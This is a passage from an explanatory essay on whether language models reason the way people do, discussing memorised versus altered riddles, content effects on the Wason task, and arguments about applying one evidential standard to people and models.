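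Fascendini and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the genuine riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. Models that could complete more riddles almost exactly also tended to solve more of them. Across individual riddles, the more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each version, reproducing the original one standard deviation more closely would raise its chance to about 59% on the original and lower it to about 43% on the altered version.

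This is good evidence that memory contributed to the models' success on genuine riddles, because it is otherwise hard to explain why remembering a riddle helps with one version and hurts with the other. But memorisation alone didn't determine how a model behaved. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same number of riddles, yet Claude usually looked for a trick that wasn't there and Gemini usually didn't.

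Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models lack the flexibility people have, but their figures for switching strategy suggest that at least one model adapted to the question more reliably than the human participants did. People looked for a trick in 63.3% of genuine riddles and 11.6% of altered ones, a difference of about 52 percentage points. The difference was 33 points for the nine models together, but 94 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which looked for a trick in an estimated 97.6% of genuine riddles and 3.4% of altered ones. The estimates for single models come from a statistical analysis and aren't strictly comparable with the raw percentages for people, but the gap is large.

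The comparison was also unequal, because people could think for as long as they liked, while Fascendini and colleagues report that extended reasoning was off for all nine models. The results may therefore not hold for models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They also report that eight of the models ran on default settings, but Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a chain of thought by default, so the models may not all have worked under the same conditions.

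The researchers also changed the scoring after registering a plan to accept only one answer per question, because they found while grading that some questions had other valid answers. For example, a cowboy who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday might have arrived just after midnight. The figures in the table count such answers as correct. Under the original rule, people scored 36.7% on genuine riddles and 77.4% on altered ones. The new rule is fairer to unexpected but sound answers, and the contrast between people and models appears under both rules.

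A more serious problem is that some altered questions are odd to ask. One is how a boat filled with people can have more than a single person on board. The official answer is that the boat is full of people. People rarely ask how something obvious is possible, so a listener could reasonably suspect a trick. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still aren't checking whether the question contains one. That reply is fair for the cowboy question, but a wrong answer to the boat question may reflect a sensible guess about what the questioner wants.

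Even so, the study shows why it's worth testing people. Most of them weren't fooled by a question that looks like a riddle. Without that result, a defender of models might have said that anyone would be misled.

### What do shared mistakes show?

On other tasks, people and models make similar mistakes. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on new problems modelled on classic experiments. In one task, which used syllogisms, both people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, much as the students in Plymouth had done 40 years earlier.

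Another task was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. In an earlier study, even professional mathematicians were right less than half the time. People do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", although the logic is the same.

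Lampinen and colleagues found that models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Their human participants did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people.

People and models also made different mistakes. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, such as D and 3. Models did this less often, but more often chose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as F. So they may have produced their answers differently, despite having similar patterns of success. The evidence for this is limited, because the models' errors depended partly on how the researchers calculated the models' scores.

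Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the similarities. Models may have copied mistakes in text that people wrote. Or people and models may have developed the same bias separately, because most of what both encounter is believable, and expecting believable conclusions usually helps. The researchers conclude that abstract reasoning may come in degrees and depend on content in both people and models.

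We can use these results to reject the argument that models aren't reasoning if content affects their answers, but not to show that models reason as people do. A model that had learned to imitate people's answers would make the same mistakes whether or not it used a human process, so the mistakes are weak evidence of one.

These models are several generations old, and current ones may be less susceptible. But the point about imitation doesn't depend on the models' age, and it applies even more strongly to Centaur, a language model that researchers trained specifically to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's success shows at most that it emulates human behaviour well on tasks described in words. The paper calls it a fallacy to credit an artificial system with a human competence just because it produces the same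 results, when the underlying mechanisms differ.

### What we already know about people

Grzankowski gives the main reason for treating people and models differently. Psychologists test whether a child understands that someone else can have a false belief, for example by asking her to point to where a person will look for some cookies. If she points to the right place, we conclude that she has understood, and we don't seriously consider that she might be an elaborate mimic.

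Grzankowski explains that this conclusion depends on much more than where the child pointed. Adults uncontroversially think about such problems, and evolutionary biology and brain studies give us good reason to believe that children's brains work in similar ways. The best explanation of the child's answer is therefore that she is doing the same kind of thing as an adult. Biologists can make a weaker version of this argument about a crow that bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle.

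A language model doesn't share our evolutionary history or our kind of brain, and it has learned from far more text than any person could read. A test that is good enough for a child may not be good enough for a model. Grzankowski claims only that a similar answer is weaker evidence of a similar process when we have no independent reason to expect the processes to be similar, not that a model must resemble a human to be intelligent.

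This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a model's exam results mean the same thing as a person's. When a student solves a pulley problem she has never seen, we can usually rule out that she has read every textbook on the subject, but we can't rule that out for a model.

But from what we know about people in general, we can infer which processes they are capable of, not which one produced a particular answer. Students who accept an invalid argument have the same kind of brain as students who reject it, and sometimes one student does both. If a friend answers "drive" to the car wash question, we have good biological reason to think she can use the fact about the car, but she may have answered "drive" because she always drives. To find out, we would have to ask her about the gift card, just as we would with a model.

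Researchers can also partly make up for their lack of background knowledge about models by looking inside them, as Grzankowski himself recommends. For example, the experiment that swapped Texas for California supports one explanation of a model's answer without assuming that the model resembles people.

### Competence and unequal standards

Scepticism about models can also go too far. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Her answer doesn't show that she has no idea what other people believe.

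*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers readily point out that a model can succeed without competence, but less often consider that it might fail despite having it. The paper uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating a failure as evidence of incompetence while overlooking some additional demand that caused it.

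One of their examples concerns grammar. Researchers can ask a model whether sentence 1, "Every child has studied", or sentence 2, "Every child have studied", is better, or they can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. If a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability but can't answer the question correctly, it has trouble with the question format rather than the grammar.

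Unequal conditions can reverse the result of a comparison. In one study, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen later added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. The riddle study may have a similar flaw, since only the people could take their time.

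This risks making competence impossible to disprove, because someone can always blame a failure on an unknown additional demand, just as a sceptic can always attribute a success to an unknown shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an example in which models did well on puzzles about letter sequences but worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to see analogies. Defenders replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly. That reply is convincing only if a model succeeds when given a tool that does the counting. If the model still failed, the defenders would have to drop that explanation.

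Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's method just because people use a different one. A model with a general method for adding would be competent at addition even if no human had ever added that way, whereas a model that stored a giant table of sums would not. This is consistent with Grzankowski's argument, since he also allows for alien forms of intelligence. It is also consistent with the warning about Centaur, which concerns whether a model shares the human competence, not whether it has any competence at all.

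In 2013, Cameron Buckner, the philosopher who gave the example of the lioness, identified a related bias in animal research. He called it "anthropofabulation", which Millière and Rathkopf explain as defining a mental ability by its human version while exaggerating how well humans perform. A researcher who defines reasoning as following logic regardless of content, and assumes that people do this, will find that animals and models fall short, but the students Evans and colleagues tested would also fall short by that definition.

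### What would a single standard require?

Grzankowski's and Buckner's arguments concern different parts of Bayes' rule, although they seem to conflict. Grzankowski's is about what we believed before the test. Buckner's is about how strong the evidence from the test is, and unequal standards are a problem when we misjudge that.

Suppose a person and a model both change their answer from "drive" to "walk" when the errand is to buy a gift card. As before, let this result be 19 times more likely if they track the constraint than if they always prefer driving. Our background knowledge might justify starting odds of 10 to 1 in favour of tracking the constraint for the person, and 10 to 1 against for the model. The test raises the odds in favour to 190 to 1 for the person and 19 to 10 for the model. We apply the same standard to both and are still much more confident about the person. With enough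 evidence from other errands, we could become equally confident about the model.

The ratio of 19 can differ between a person and a model on some tests. If a test has been online for a year, the model may have memorised it, while most people won't have seen it, so a person's correct answer would be better evidence. But the ratio doesn't shrink just because the system is a machine. Someone who thinks a model's correct answer is weaker evidence has to explain what could have produced it without the relevant fact, and why that explanation is less likely for a person.

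A single standard for people and models is therefore still justified in this form. Under it, we can't deny that a model reasons merely because irrelevant content affects it or because it can't explain itself accurately, since the same is true of people. We also can't require a model to justify every step, because Carroll's regress shows that nobody could. But a defender of models can't use the Moses illusion to excuse a failure on altered riddles. The comparison with people has to use the test the model failed, and most people answered the altered riddles correctly, even though people fall for the illusion.

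Comparing people and models on the same prompts is the best way to apply the standard, provided both have similar instructions, examples and time to think. The distance sweeps still lack such a comparison because Li and colleagues varied the distance only for models. We don't know whether people would be more likely to say "drive" if the car wash were five kilometres away instead of 50 metres. If so, the influence of distance would no longer be a reason to think that models answer the question in a fundamentally different way from people.
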